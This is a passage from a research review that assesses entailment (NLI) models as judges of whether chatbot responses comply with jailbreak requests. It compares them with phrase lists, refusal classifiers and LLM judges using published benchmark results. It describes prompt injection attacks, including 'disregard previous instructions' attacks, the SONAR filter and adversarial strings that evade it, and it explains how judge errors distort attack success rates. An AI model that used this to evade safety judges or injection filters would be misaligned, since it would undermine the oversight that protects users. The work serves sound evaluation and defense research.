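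The mildest shift is from one entailment dataset to another. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, then tested them on a dataset outside their training data. One test set was SICK, which has about 10,000 sentence pairs that a program built from photo and video captions. On average, the models scored 24.9 percentage points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than on a familiar one. BERT had the smallest drop, at 22.5 points. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

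| BERT trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | Not reported | 59.1 |

The averages are hard to interpret because they compare scores on different test sets, some harder than others. It is fairer to compare scores on the same test set. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 8.5 points lower when trained on SNLI than when trained on MultiNLI. On SNLI, it scored 10.0 points lower when trained on MultiNLI than when trained on SNLI. The five other models' scores dropped by 16 to 22 points in the same comparisons, roughly twice as much as BERT's.

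The SICK results are more worrying. BERT trained on SNLI did much worse on SICK than on MultiNLI, even though SICK and SNLI both consist of captions. SNLI and MultiNLI cover different subjects, but their crowd workers received very similar instructions. How the pairs were made, and what their labels mean, therefore seems to matter more than what they are about. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that SICK appears to use a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the logical one. More data of the same kind helped little, since adding MultiNLI to SNLI raised accuracy on SICK by only 2.2 points.

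For an entailment judge, both the text and the kind of hypothesis are unfamiliar. However, three-way accuracy may make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the errors on SICK probably confuse neutral with contradiction. Those errors don't affect the result if the judge uses a content hypothesis and merges the two labels.

### Are these only problems of older models?

BERT dates from 2018, and few researchers would choose it as a judge today. If newer models have overcome its weaknesses, much of the evidence against entailment judges is out of date. *Adversarial NLI* offers a way to check, because each of its three rounds targeted a stronger model than the round before.

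For each ANLI example, a crowd worker received a premise and a label, then wrote hypotheses until the model misclassified one or the worker ran out of tries. Other people then checked that the intended label was correct. The test sets contain only pairs that the target model misclassified, so BERT, the target in round 1, scores 0% on that round. RoBERTa models were the targets in rounds 2 and 3. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 33% on ANLI.

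| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT: the same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT: the same, plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

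Trained on the same data as BERT, RoBERTa correctly labelled almost half of the pairs that BERT had mislabelled. It also became harder for workers to write hypotheses that the models got wrong. The share of their hypotheses that the model mislabelled and that passed the check fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.6% in round 3, and the median number of tries rose from two to four.

But workers could still find new weaknesses, and training on old ones was of limited help against them. BERT is the better test of this because workers weren't trying to fool it in round 3. Adding the first two rounds to its training data raised its round 3 accuracy from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is no better than guessing. Adding round 3's own training data raised it to 46.1%. The models may also have partly learned the habits of particular writers. On pairs by workers who wrote none of the training data, the best-trained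 RoBERTa scored 49.7%, compared with 53.7% on all of ANLI.

Training on FEVER and ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI from 31.1% to 53.7% but changed its MultiNLI score by only 0.2 points. A high MultiNLI score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles difficult pairs well. A model trained on ANLI is probably the safer choice of judge, partly because ANLI's premises are longer than SNLI's and its third round includes how-to instructions from WikiHow. Those passages are among the closest things in entailment training data to a compliant answer.

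Progress on the errors described earlier has been uneven. RoBERTa handled partial word overlap better than BERT, but complete overlap and added negation still caused many errors. Many current entailment models use the later DeBERTa-v3 network and train on a wider mix of data, which can include WANLI, a set of pairs that a language model wrote and people revised. These changes probably help, but the ANLI results suggest that better training mostly fixes errors resembling those in the new data, and none of these datasets was designed around refusals.

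Current general-purpose language models are much more capable and would probably avoid most of these mistakes. That isn't a strong argument for an entailment judge, because a researcher willing to run a large language model can ask it directly whether the response complies, with the full definition of compliance in the prompt. The case for an entailment model depends on its being small, cheap to run and stable, so the errors that matter are those of small models.

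### Safe and unsafe advice

One study, *SAFETEXT* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022), has run entailment models on text about physical danger. Its dataset contains 367 everyday scenarios, each with safe and unsafe advice. The unsafe advice came from joke forums on Reddit, and the researchers kept only advice that a child might not recognise as dangerous. When someone burns popcorn in the microwave, for example, the safe advice is to open the windows and the unsafe advice is to microwave a can of air freshener.

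The researchers used the scenario as the premise and the advice as the hypothesis, which resembles construction (c), where the request is the premise and the response is the hypothesis. They tested three RoBERTa-large models on 1,095 safe and 370 unsafe pieces of advice. The third model has the same architecture and training data as the model that garak's MustContradictNLI uses. All figures are percentages.

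| Training data | Unsafe advice labelled neutral | Unsafe advice labelled contradiction | Safe advice labelled contradiction | Scenarios where safe advice had the higher entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 81.9 | 17.8 | 5.9 | 77 |
| SNLI | 66.7 | 32.4 | 7.1 | 83 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 90.0 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 89 |

Levy and colleagues argue that a model with some common sense about safety should label unsafe advice a contradiction, because nobody should act that way in the scenario. They take the many neutral labels as evidence that the models lack a strong concept of safety. That may be true, but neutral is arguably the correct label, because a scenario such as "If someone burns popcorn in the microwave" doesn't make any piece of advice true or false. The models applied the labels as they had been trained to, and entailment training doesn't cover whether advice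 is safe.

The results support the earlier prediction that construction (c) would produce mostly neutral labels. Although safe advice is a fitting response to its scenario, the three models labelled only 0.6% to 2.3% of it as entailed, so a judge that required entailment would have missed nearly all of it.

The order of the scores was more informative than the labels. In 77% to 89% of scenarios, safe advice had a higher average entailment score than unsafe advice, although both averages were below 0.1. The model with the most varied training data ranked the advice best, even though it also assigned the neutral label most often. Comparing scores might therefore work better than using a fixed threshold of 0.5, but a compliance judge usually scores only one response per request, with no matched response for comparison.

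Contradiction labels would also make a poor detector of unsafe advice. The model trained on SNLI would flag about 120 of the 370 unsafe pieces, along with 78 safe ones. The best-trained model would flag 37 unsafe pieces and 24 safe ones. About two in five warnings from each model would be wrong. Levy and colleagues asked GPT-3 directly whether each text might cause harm, and it correctly classified 75.9% of the unsafe advice and 88.8% of the safe advice.

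SAFETEXT measures whether advice is safe and not whether it fulfils a request, so its entailment scores can't be read as accuracy on compliance.

### A filter for injected instructions

The most favourable evidence comes from computer security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, hoping that a language model will obey them. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, a filter that uses an entailment model to find and delete such instructions before the language model reads the document.

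SONAR splits the document into sentences and compares each sentence $S_i$ with the user's instruction $I$ in both directions. If $p_E$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, with the premise first, the two scores are:

$$a_i = p_E(I,S_i) - p_C(I,S_i) \qquad\qquad c_i = p_C(S_i,I)$$

A sentence that conflicts with the instruction should have a low $a_i$ and a high $c_i$. SONAR converts both to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average for that document, and combines them:

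$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

SONAR marks sentences with unusually high $q_i$ as "seeds". It also tests each sentence against descriptive hypotheses such as "This sentence is an instruction or command", and adds any that score at least 0.5 to the seeds. It then deletes the seeds, along with nearby sentences that also conflict with the instruction or are closely related to a seed.

The next table shows how often injected instructions influenced a language model's answers on BIPIA, a benchmark of such attacks. The last column divides the rate with the SONAR filter by the rate without it. This is roughly the share of otherwise successful attacks that got through, assuming the filter didn't cause any new successes.

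| Task | Attacks that succeeded without a filter | With SONAR | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Question answering | 26.5% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Summaries | 32.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Code | 83.0% | 15.0% | 18% |

SONAR had the lowest rate of the eleven conditions, which included nine other defences, on every task. It takes about 0.04 seconds to process a short clean document on one graphics card. An entailment model can provide useful information about text very different from its training data.

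These are error rates for the whole filter, not for the entailment model alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, Datta and colleagues tested deleting only the seeds and leaving the neighbouring sentences in place. The success rate of attacks that told the model to disregard its previous instructions rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The filter's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the steps built around the sentence scores.

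Mistakes also matter less for SONAR than for a compliance judge. SONAR deletes the most suspicious sentence even when it flags none. On clean documents, its deletions lowered the score for completing the user's task by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the language model, because losing one harmless sentence seldom ruins a document. A compliance judge that wrongly flags one sentence can count a safe response as a successful attack.

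The method also relies on contrast within the document. Datta and colleagues use z-scores because the typical contradiction score varies between documents, so a suspicious sentence may stand out from its neighbours even if its score is far below 0.5. Chat responses often lack this contrast, because every sentence of a burglary plan may contribute to the plan and every sentence of a refusal may decline. The method might work better on mixed responses, such as a disclaimer followed by a plan, because the two parts should look different.

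The hypothesis about commands is the part most relevant to compliance, because it concerns what a sentence does rather than what it is about. Removing this test raised the success rate of the "disregard" attacks from 1.4% to 2.4%, so the test caught a few attacks that the other scores missed. Removing it also improved performance on the user's task for all four kinds of attack, which suggests that the test was deleting harmless sentences too. This is modest evidence that entailment models can recognise commands, but recognising that a set of commands fulfils a particular request is harder.

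Changing the entailment model made less difference than the ANLI results might suggest. The same attacks on 208 test prompts succeeded seven times (3.4%) with BART-large, three times (1.4%) with the smaller DeBERTa-v3 model and once (0.5%) with the larger one. DeBERTa seems better, but there were too few successes to tell by how much.

The researchers also attacked the filter itself by adding strings of tokens that lowered the contradiction score $c_i$. No more than 1.9% of these attacks succeeded, partly because SONAR's other tests still flagged the sentences. A judge with a single hypothesis would have no second test. An attack algorithm that tries many prompts and keeps those with the highest-scoring responses may therefore select responses that such a judge mislabels.

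Code was the hardest task for SONAR and for every other defence. Datta and colleagues attribute SONAR's difficulty to its reliance on sentences, which code doesn't have. The same problem would affect an entailment judge reading the code a model writes when a user asks for malware.

### Unstable results in garak

Tests of garak might show how well its entailment detector works. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They scored about 23,000 responses twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with Grok-4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Both evaluations used the same responses, so any difference in scores came from the evaluators.

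The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims.

The researchers then used GPT-5.2's labels as a reference. Across the 22 unstable categories, the default detectors matched these labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89%. For Misleading, the default detector matched them on 2.0% of responses and Grok-4.1 on 93.7%. A person checked 200 of GPT-5.2's labels and agreed with 93% of them, but only about eight came from each of the 25 categories, so the figures for Misleading depend almost entirely on labels from language models.

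The entailment model MustContradictNLI belongs to this category, but the 97% is more likely to have come from garak's main detector for false claims, a refutation classifier. Erez and colleagues don't name the detector, but they used garak's defaults, most of which are rule-based. garak uses MustContradictNLI only as an extra detector for false claims, and the garak documentation lists it as inactive by default, though the documentation may not match version 0.13.2, which the researchers used.

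The same documentation gives an accuracy of 95% for the refutation classifier. A detector that is right on 2% of yes-or-no questions would be right on 98% if all its answers were reversed, so it isn't guessing. A reversed label in the software or a large difference in how the evaluators define success could produce this result. A label mix-up could also affect an entailment judge, because entailment models don't all list their three labels in the same order. Checking even 20 responses by hand should reveal an error of this size.

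AVID has results for the entailment detector itself. Besides the Mistral run described earlier, it has records for Kimi-K2 and LFM2-24B, each with 150 responses to false claims. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed each detector, so a higher number means the model appears to have corrected more of the claims.

| Model | Entailment detector | Refutation classifier | Keyword list |
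|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 36.7 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 44.7 |
| LFM2-24B | 22.0 | 64.7 | 51.3 |

The totals alone show that the detectors often disagreed on individual responses. The refutation classifier and the entailment detector must have given different verdicts on at least 45% of Mistral's responses, 29% of Kimi-K2's and 43% of LFM2's. The choice of detector also changes which model looks best. Kimi-K2 ranks first under the entailment detector, second under the classifier and last under the keyword list.

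Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so we can't tell which detector was right. The entailment detector's low pass rates fit the prediction that it would count neutral responses as hits. Refusals to discuss the claim are one kind of neutral response, but they probably don't explain the Mistral result, because another detector that looks for standard refusal messages found none in the 150 responses. The remaining hits could be responses that accepted the false claim, corrections that the entailment model failed to recognise, or answers that the 256-token limit cut off before they corrected the claim.

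In an earlier study, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) checked garak's detectors against over a thousand responses they had labelled by hand. In its worst category, garak was wrong about 37% of successful attacks. The garak attacks they list include jailbreaks and malware requests but not false claims, so their labels don't cover the entailment detector either.

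### The missing direct test

The most informative experiment would be to run an off-the-shelf entailment model on responses that people have labelled as compliance or refusal. No such study appears to have been published, although several recent studies have tested other judges this way.

None of the following four studies included an entailment model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human labels. Five use a general-purpose language model, and the sixth is a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour. Davis and colleagues compared their own method with a list of refusal phrases and two other ways of prompting a language model. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a phrase list, GPT-4o and SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned judge on 200 responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested phrase matching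 and WildGuard, a safety classifier, on responses to the 450 XSTest prompts.

It isn't clear why entailment models haven't been tested. Researchers may have assumed that they would do badly, or may have compared only the judges that other jailbreak papers use. Without a test, an attack success rate measured with an entailment judge currently has no known error rate. The lack of a test isn't evidence that the models fail, though, and the security results give some reason to think they could contribute.

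The experiment would take little work because the labelled responses already exist. Mu used two datasets that would complement each other. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, each labelled as failed, partly successful or successful. Counting partial success as compliance would match the definition used here. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out explicit refusals, so a judge can't do well on it just by recognising "I can't help with that." People labelled only 73 of these responses as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never reported compliance would be right 78% of the time. An entailment model would have to beat that figure to be useful.

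A good result on these datasets wouldn't show that the judge is reliable on current chat models. JailbreakQR's responses come from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are older than the models that explain their refusals at length and offer alternatives. Both datasets are entirely in English. To use the judge on newer models, a researcher would need to add a few hundred of those models' responses, with enough deflections and mixed responses to measure the errors on each.

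## Refusal classifiers and language-model judges on the same task

Researchers have tested several alternatives to entailment models against human labels, mainly lists of refusal phrases, small encoders (networks like BERT) trained to recognise refusals, and language models with written instructions. The results help show which errors come from entailment models and which come from the task. If unrelated judges all mislabel the same kind of response, replacing the entailment model may not help.

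### Phrase matching

The simplest judge counts a response as compliance unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested one such list on 300 responses labelled by three experts, and the list agreed with the majority label on 56.0% of them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured 62% agreement on 100 responses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested a list on 50 responses and found that it recognised every response that complied but only 36% of the refusals.

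*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced the PAIR attack, had earlier reported a better result, with a phrase list agreeing with experts on 80% of 100 responses. Davis and colleagues used larger sets of human-labelled responses from the jailbreak benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and checked only how each response began.

In the table, the false positive rate is the share of non-compliant responses that the list labelled compliant, and the false negative rate is the share of compliant responses that it missed. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the agreement for a judge that never labels a response compliant.

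| Test | Responses | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Agreement if never reporting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* | 100 | 80% | 23% | 16% | 57% |
| Chao and colleagues | 300 | 56% | 64% | 9% | 63% |
| Park and colleagues | 100 | 62% | 53% | 13% | 62% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 68% | 64% | 0% | 50% |
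| Davis and colleagues, HarmBench | 596 | 72% | 44% | 10% | 55% |
| Davis and colleagues, StrongREJECT | 1,361 | 46% | 67% | 4% | 79% |

In three of the six tests, phrase matching was no more accurate than labeling every response noncompliant. Most of its errors were false positives for compliance, because a response can fail to comply without using any phrase on the list.

A third of the 300 responses behind the JailbreakBench figure answer harmless XSTest prompts. A helpful answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase, so the list counts it as a successful jailbreak. But even if the list mislabelled all 100 of these, it must also have mislabelled at least 22 of the 90 failed jailbreaks.

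How well a phrase list works also depends on which model wrote the refusals. garak's MitigationBypass detector uses phrases from ChatGPT messages in the training data for Vicuna, a 2023 chat model. Yang and colleagues studied a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and concluded that simple patterns couldn't cover the variety of its refusals.

An entailment judge that uses the refusal hypothesis should make many of the same false positives, even if it recognises more ways of refusing. These errors come from treating any response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a better language model wouldn't remove them.

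### Small encoders trained on refusals

A trained encoder learns from labelled responses instead of relying on a fixed list. ProtectAI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* describes a widely downloaded example with 82 million parameters. The card reports 98.87% accuracy on the model's own evaluation set, with a precision of 92.8% (the share of its refusal labels that were correct) and a recall of 98.1% (the share of refusals it found).

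These figures are weak evidence of how well the model would do elsewhere. About 10% of the data are refusals, so a classifier that labeled everything a normal answer would be about 90% accurate. The refusals also come from different datasets than the normal answers, so a classifier could score well by learning any difference between the datasets, such as length or formatting, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers used cues in SNLI. Testing on held-out examples from the same datasets can't reveal this problem, because they contain the same differences. ProtectAI warns that the model may do badly on styles or topics missing from its training data.

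garak's newer refusal detector has similar limitations. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, so it should be able to read almost any chat response in full. ProtectAI's sample code, by contrast, cuts responses off at 512 tokens. garak's developers trained the detector on about 19,900 synthetic examples, which may express refusal more clearly than real responses do. Its documentation gives no accuracy figure. It also records a hit whenever a response doesn't refuse, so a lecture on burglary should count as a failure of the model's safety training even if the detector works perfectly.

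A refusal classifier's training labels determine how it treats mixed responses, such as those that comply but add a disclaimer. In *Refusal Classifier*, natong19 describes an encoder trained on 112,102 examples to detect refusals, disclaimers, moralising and unsolicited advice under a single label. This model is useful for finding annoying answers, but as a compliance judge it would probably label a burglary plan with a disclaimer as a refusal.

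One encoder, a fine-tuned BERT, has been tested as a jailbreak judge on data collected by other researchers. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* compared it with five other judges. BERT agreed with the experts on 66% of the 100 responses, 14 percentage points less than the phrase list. It had a false positive rate of 4% but missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Reuter and Schulze's BERT was right on 96.5% of responses similar to its training data. The two models had different training data and possibly different definitions of success, so unfamiliar text may not explain the whole gap.

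The evidence on transfer is better for the HarmBench classifier, because researchers have tested it on several sets of human labels. The classifier is a 13-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge jailbreaks, which makes it far larger than an encoder. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested it on HarmBench's own validation set, and JailbreakBench and *JailMeter* tested it on their own human-labeled sets. Some of the error rates below are calculated from published precision and recall.

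| Test set | Responses | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set | 596 | 90.1% | 16% | 3% |
| JailbreakBench | 300 | 78.3% | 27% | 13% |
| JailMeter-Eva | 330 | 80.3% | 21% | 15% |

Both kinds of error were more common on the other teams' data, again only partly because the text was unfamiliar. Many of the false positives in JailbreakBench were on the harmless XSTest exchanges, and JailMeter-Eva leaves out explicit refusals and requires a complete answer. But anyone who borrows a judge faces the same differences, so 90% would be too optimistic an estimate for a new study.

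The fairest comparison for an entailment judge is an encoder of the same type trained on compliance labels. The two would have similar running costs, speeds and input limits, so a difference in accuracy would mostly reflect their training. A comparison with GPT-4 would also reflect its much greater size. Ideally, a researcher would train one copy of an encoder on entailment pairs and another on labelled responses, then test both on responses from chat models that appear in neither training set.

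The encoder in this comparison should take both the request and the response as input. ProtectAI's model and garak's detector classify the response alone, so they can't detect whether it addresses the request. An entailment judge with a content hypothesis also receives the request, which is its main potential advantage over these refusal classifiers.

### Language-model judges

Large language models have agreed with human labels most often. GPT-4 matched the experts on 88% of responses in the PAIR comparison, 90.3% in JailbreakBench and 92% in Park and colleagues' test. The experts in these studies agreed with each other about 93% to 95% of the time. Llama-3-70B reached 90.7% in JailbreakBench, and Chao and colleagues chose it for their benchmark because anyone can download it and reproduce the results. They couldn't use Llama-3-8B because it often refused to act as a judge.

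Newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, agreed with the experts on only 74% of the responses in the PAIR comparison and missed 51% of the jailbreaks.

Small language models have been much less reliable. Gao used three models with 7 billion parameters or fewer to judge whether responses from the HarmBench validation set complied. The responses they labeled compliant usually were, with precision between 81% and 94%, but the models identified only 6%, 17% and 65% of the compliant responses. Gao didn't tune the prompt, so better instructions might have helped.

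Davis and colleagues found similar problems with newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and designed a different test to address them. Their "semantic reconstruction game" splits the judgement into smaller steps:

1. A language model reads only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. It ignores anything the response merely mentions or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the response counts as a failed jailbreak.
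2. The model writes five decoys, which are requests similar to the original but with a different action or outcome.
3. The model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and chooses the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither.
4. The response counts as compliance if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

For the warning about burglary, the reconstructed request might be "Explain why burglary is wrong." This shares a topic with the original request but asks for something else, so it should lose. The game therefore targets the confusion between sharing a request's topic and fulfilling it, which could also mislead an entailment judge. It needs at least seven model calls for a response with any content, so it lacks the low compute requirements that make entailment models attractive.

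Davis and colleagues tested the game on human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses. They chose types of response that judges often get wrong, and used 34 of each. The table shows the percentage of responses mislabelled. The ranges cover three models (Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B), and "direct question" means asking the model whether the response complies.

| Response type | Phrase list | Direct question | Reconstruction game |
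|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 6 | 0–38 | 0 |
| Specific refusal | 12 | 0–23 | 0–3 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0 | 0–24 | 0–3 |
| Incoherent response | 100 | 0 | 3–11 |
| Incomplete answer | 0 | 26–79 | 33–61 |
| Substantive answer | 12 | 30–82 | 19–64 |

With the direct question, Qwen and Ministral rarely mislabelled a refusal but missed at least two thirds of the answers that complied. Gemma found most of the compliant answers but counted 38% of generic refusals as compliance. It did better on refusals that named the request, so words repeated from the request don't seem to explain its mistakes.

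The game nearly eliminated false positives on refusals, but it still missed many compliant answers. Davis and colleagues trace this to two quantities:

- $\alpha$, the share of compliant responses from which the model can't reconstruct the request
- $\beta$, the share of non-compliant responses from which it can

Averaged over the three models, $\beta$ was at most 1% for each type of refusal and 6% for incoherent responses, but $\alpha$ was about 43% for incomplete answers and 40% for substantive ones. These are estimates because a language model graded the reconstructions for correctness. They support the earlier prediction that some compliant responses contain too little information to link them to the request. An entailment judge with a content hypothesis is given the request, but it would still have to detect the link.

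The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. With a direct question, the measured success rate of the I-GCG jailbreak on 50 requests was 6% with Qwen as the judge, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma. With the game, it ranged from 36% to 48%. Davis and colleagues attribute the larger range to changing only the judge model, but each model also guided its own run of the attack, so the three didn't score the same responses.

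Their HarmBench results allow a cleaner comparison, because all the models judged the same 596 responses. People labelled 45% of these as successful jailbreaks. According to the published counts, Qwen labelled 1% as successful, Ministral 3% and Gemma 36%. The models therefore disagree even without the effect on the attack.

JailMeter has the highest reported accuracy of any judge described here, 97.27% on the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva. It uses GPT-4o mini to divide a response into chunks and select those relevant to the request. Other model calls check whether the selection is relevant and concise, and the process repeats until the selection stops improving. A final call decides whether the selected text fully answers the request.

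Eight other judges scored between 29% and 81% on the same data, even though six of them also used GPT-4o mini. One labelled nearly every response a success. Another, the safety classifier Llama Guard, detected none of the successful jailbreaks and scored 77.88%, the score a judge would get by never reporting compliance.

Some of JailMeter's lead probably comes from using the same definition as the labels. Its developers labelled the responses by whether they gave a complete answer, then wrote a judge that applies the same rule. The other judges' prompts use criteria such as harmfulness or policy violations. JailMeter's final prompt scored 87.88% without any text selection, and one round of selection raised this to 90.91%, so removing irrelevant text also seems to help.

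The developers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the full system, which raised its score from 81.68% to 95.15%. Small judges can therefore be accurate if their training matches the task, at least on responses like these. Off-the-shelf entailment models haven't had such training.

### Sensitivity to style

The style of a response can also affect a language-model judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 JailbreakBench responses, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles without changing the meaning. A person relabelled the rewritten responses and agreed with at least 99% of the original labels.

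The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were retold as stories. ShieldGemma's false negative rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's did not rise, though it produced slightly more false positives. All four judges were slightly more accurate when the responses were rewritten as bullet points. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one accounts for two percentage points, but the increases for stories are too large to dismiss.

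In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eight judges and 600 responses. They added text before or after each response to change its tone, without altering the response itself. They also measured how often each judge's answer changed on identical input, to separate the effect of style from random variation.

Most of the judges barely changed their verdicts. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although its verdicts differed on only 0.5% of identical inputs. The same addition changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 changed up to 12.3% of its verdicts, while another safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed no more than 1.2%.

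When Zhou and colleagues used the grading prompt to tell GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. An entailment judge can't follow an instruction like this. A researcher could reword the hypothesis, but the hate speech results suggest the effect would be hard to predict.

Style can also distort comparisons between chat models. In the worst case for GPT-4o mini, 39% of its verdicts on Vicuna's responses changed, compared with 8% for GPT-4's responses. An error rate averaged over several chat models can therefore hide a much higher rate for one of them.

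*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Four safety judges were on average only slightly better than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels on responses from four chat models under five kinds of attack. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably score higher on a normal mixture of responses. The result is most relevant to attacks that keep whatever a judge flags.

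No published study appears to have measured how style affects an entailment model's judgments. Entailment models are trained on short, plain sentences, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than these judges, especially on stories.

### Which errors are specific to entailment judges

Many of the predicted errors aren't specific to entailment models. Any judge that looks only for refusal will count warnings and off-topic answers as compliance, and one with a short input limit can miss content late in a response. Incomplete answers caused many errors even for language models with billions of parameters, and unfamiliar styles caused errors for judges trained specifically on safety. Replacing an entailment model with one of these judges might reduce such errors but wouldn't eliminate them.

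Other errors come from the entailment format. A researcher can inflate an entailment model's results by dropping the neutral label, which phrase lists and language-model judges don't have. Entailment models also need a hypothesis template. The other two methods don't, although language-model judges can be as sensitive to their prompts as entailment models are to their templates.

Word overlap is the clearest predicted weakness of the content hypothesis. If the prediction holds, an entailment judge will make more errors on specific refusals, which name the request, than on generic ones. The direct language-model judges did not show this pattern. Qwen and Ministral made almost no errors on either type, and Gemma made fewer on specific refusals. The phrase list made more errors on specific refusals, but the difference was only two responses out of 34. A researcher could use the same comparison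 to test an entailment judge for this weakness.

Errors involving negation are harder to attribute to one kind of judge. Like entailment models, phrase lists and refusal classifiers can give too much weight to words such as "cannot". But they are designed to detect such words, so they should seldom miss them, whereas an entailment model might.

The final table compares the three alternatives with an entailment judge that uses a content hypothesis and keeps the neutral label. The measured percentages are error rates from Davis and colleagues, and those for language-model judges are from the direct question. The measured result for phrase lists on mixed responses comes from Vasisht and colleagues, who didn't give a separate rate for those responses. Published results for refusal encoders aren't divided by response type, so the refusal encoder column contains only predictions.

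| Response type | Phrase list | Refusal encoder | Language-model judge, 8–12 billion parameters | Entailment judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | Measured: 6% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct | Measured: 0–38% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct |
| Specific refusal | Measured: 12% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct | Measured: 0–23% wrong | Predicted: false positives from word overlap |
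| Refusal with a safe alternative | Measured: 0% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct | Measured: 0–24% wrong | Predicted: false positives, especially if scored by sentence |
| Deflection | Predicted: false positives | Predicted: false positives, unless the training labels count warnings as refusals | Predicted: some false positives on related answers | Predicted: false positives from word overlap |
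| Incoherent text | Measured: 100% wrong | Predicted: false positives | Measured: 0% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct, unless the text repeats the request |
| Partial compliance | Measured: 0% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct | Measured: 26–79% wrong | Predicted: false negatives |
| Full compliance | Measured: 12% wrong | Predicted: mostly correct | Measured: 30–82% wrong | Predicted: false negatives when the answer uses different words from the request |
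| Mixed response | Measured: false negatives | Predicted: false negatives | Predicted: depends on the grading prompt | Predicted: correct if the requested content fits the input limit and outweighs the refusal |

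## How labelling errors change a reported attack success rate

The effect of a judge's errors on an attack success rate depends on how often the model really complies. If $\theta$ is the true rate of compliance, FPR the judge's false positive rate and TPR its true positive rate (the share of compliant responses that it catches), the judge will on average report:

$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\theta + \text{FPR}\times(1-\theta)$$

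Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15 (invented figures, like the others in this section that have no named source). The judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 compliant responses and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. The reported attack success rate is therefore 22.5%, more than twice the true 10%, and only 40% of the flagged responses are compliant.

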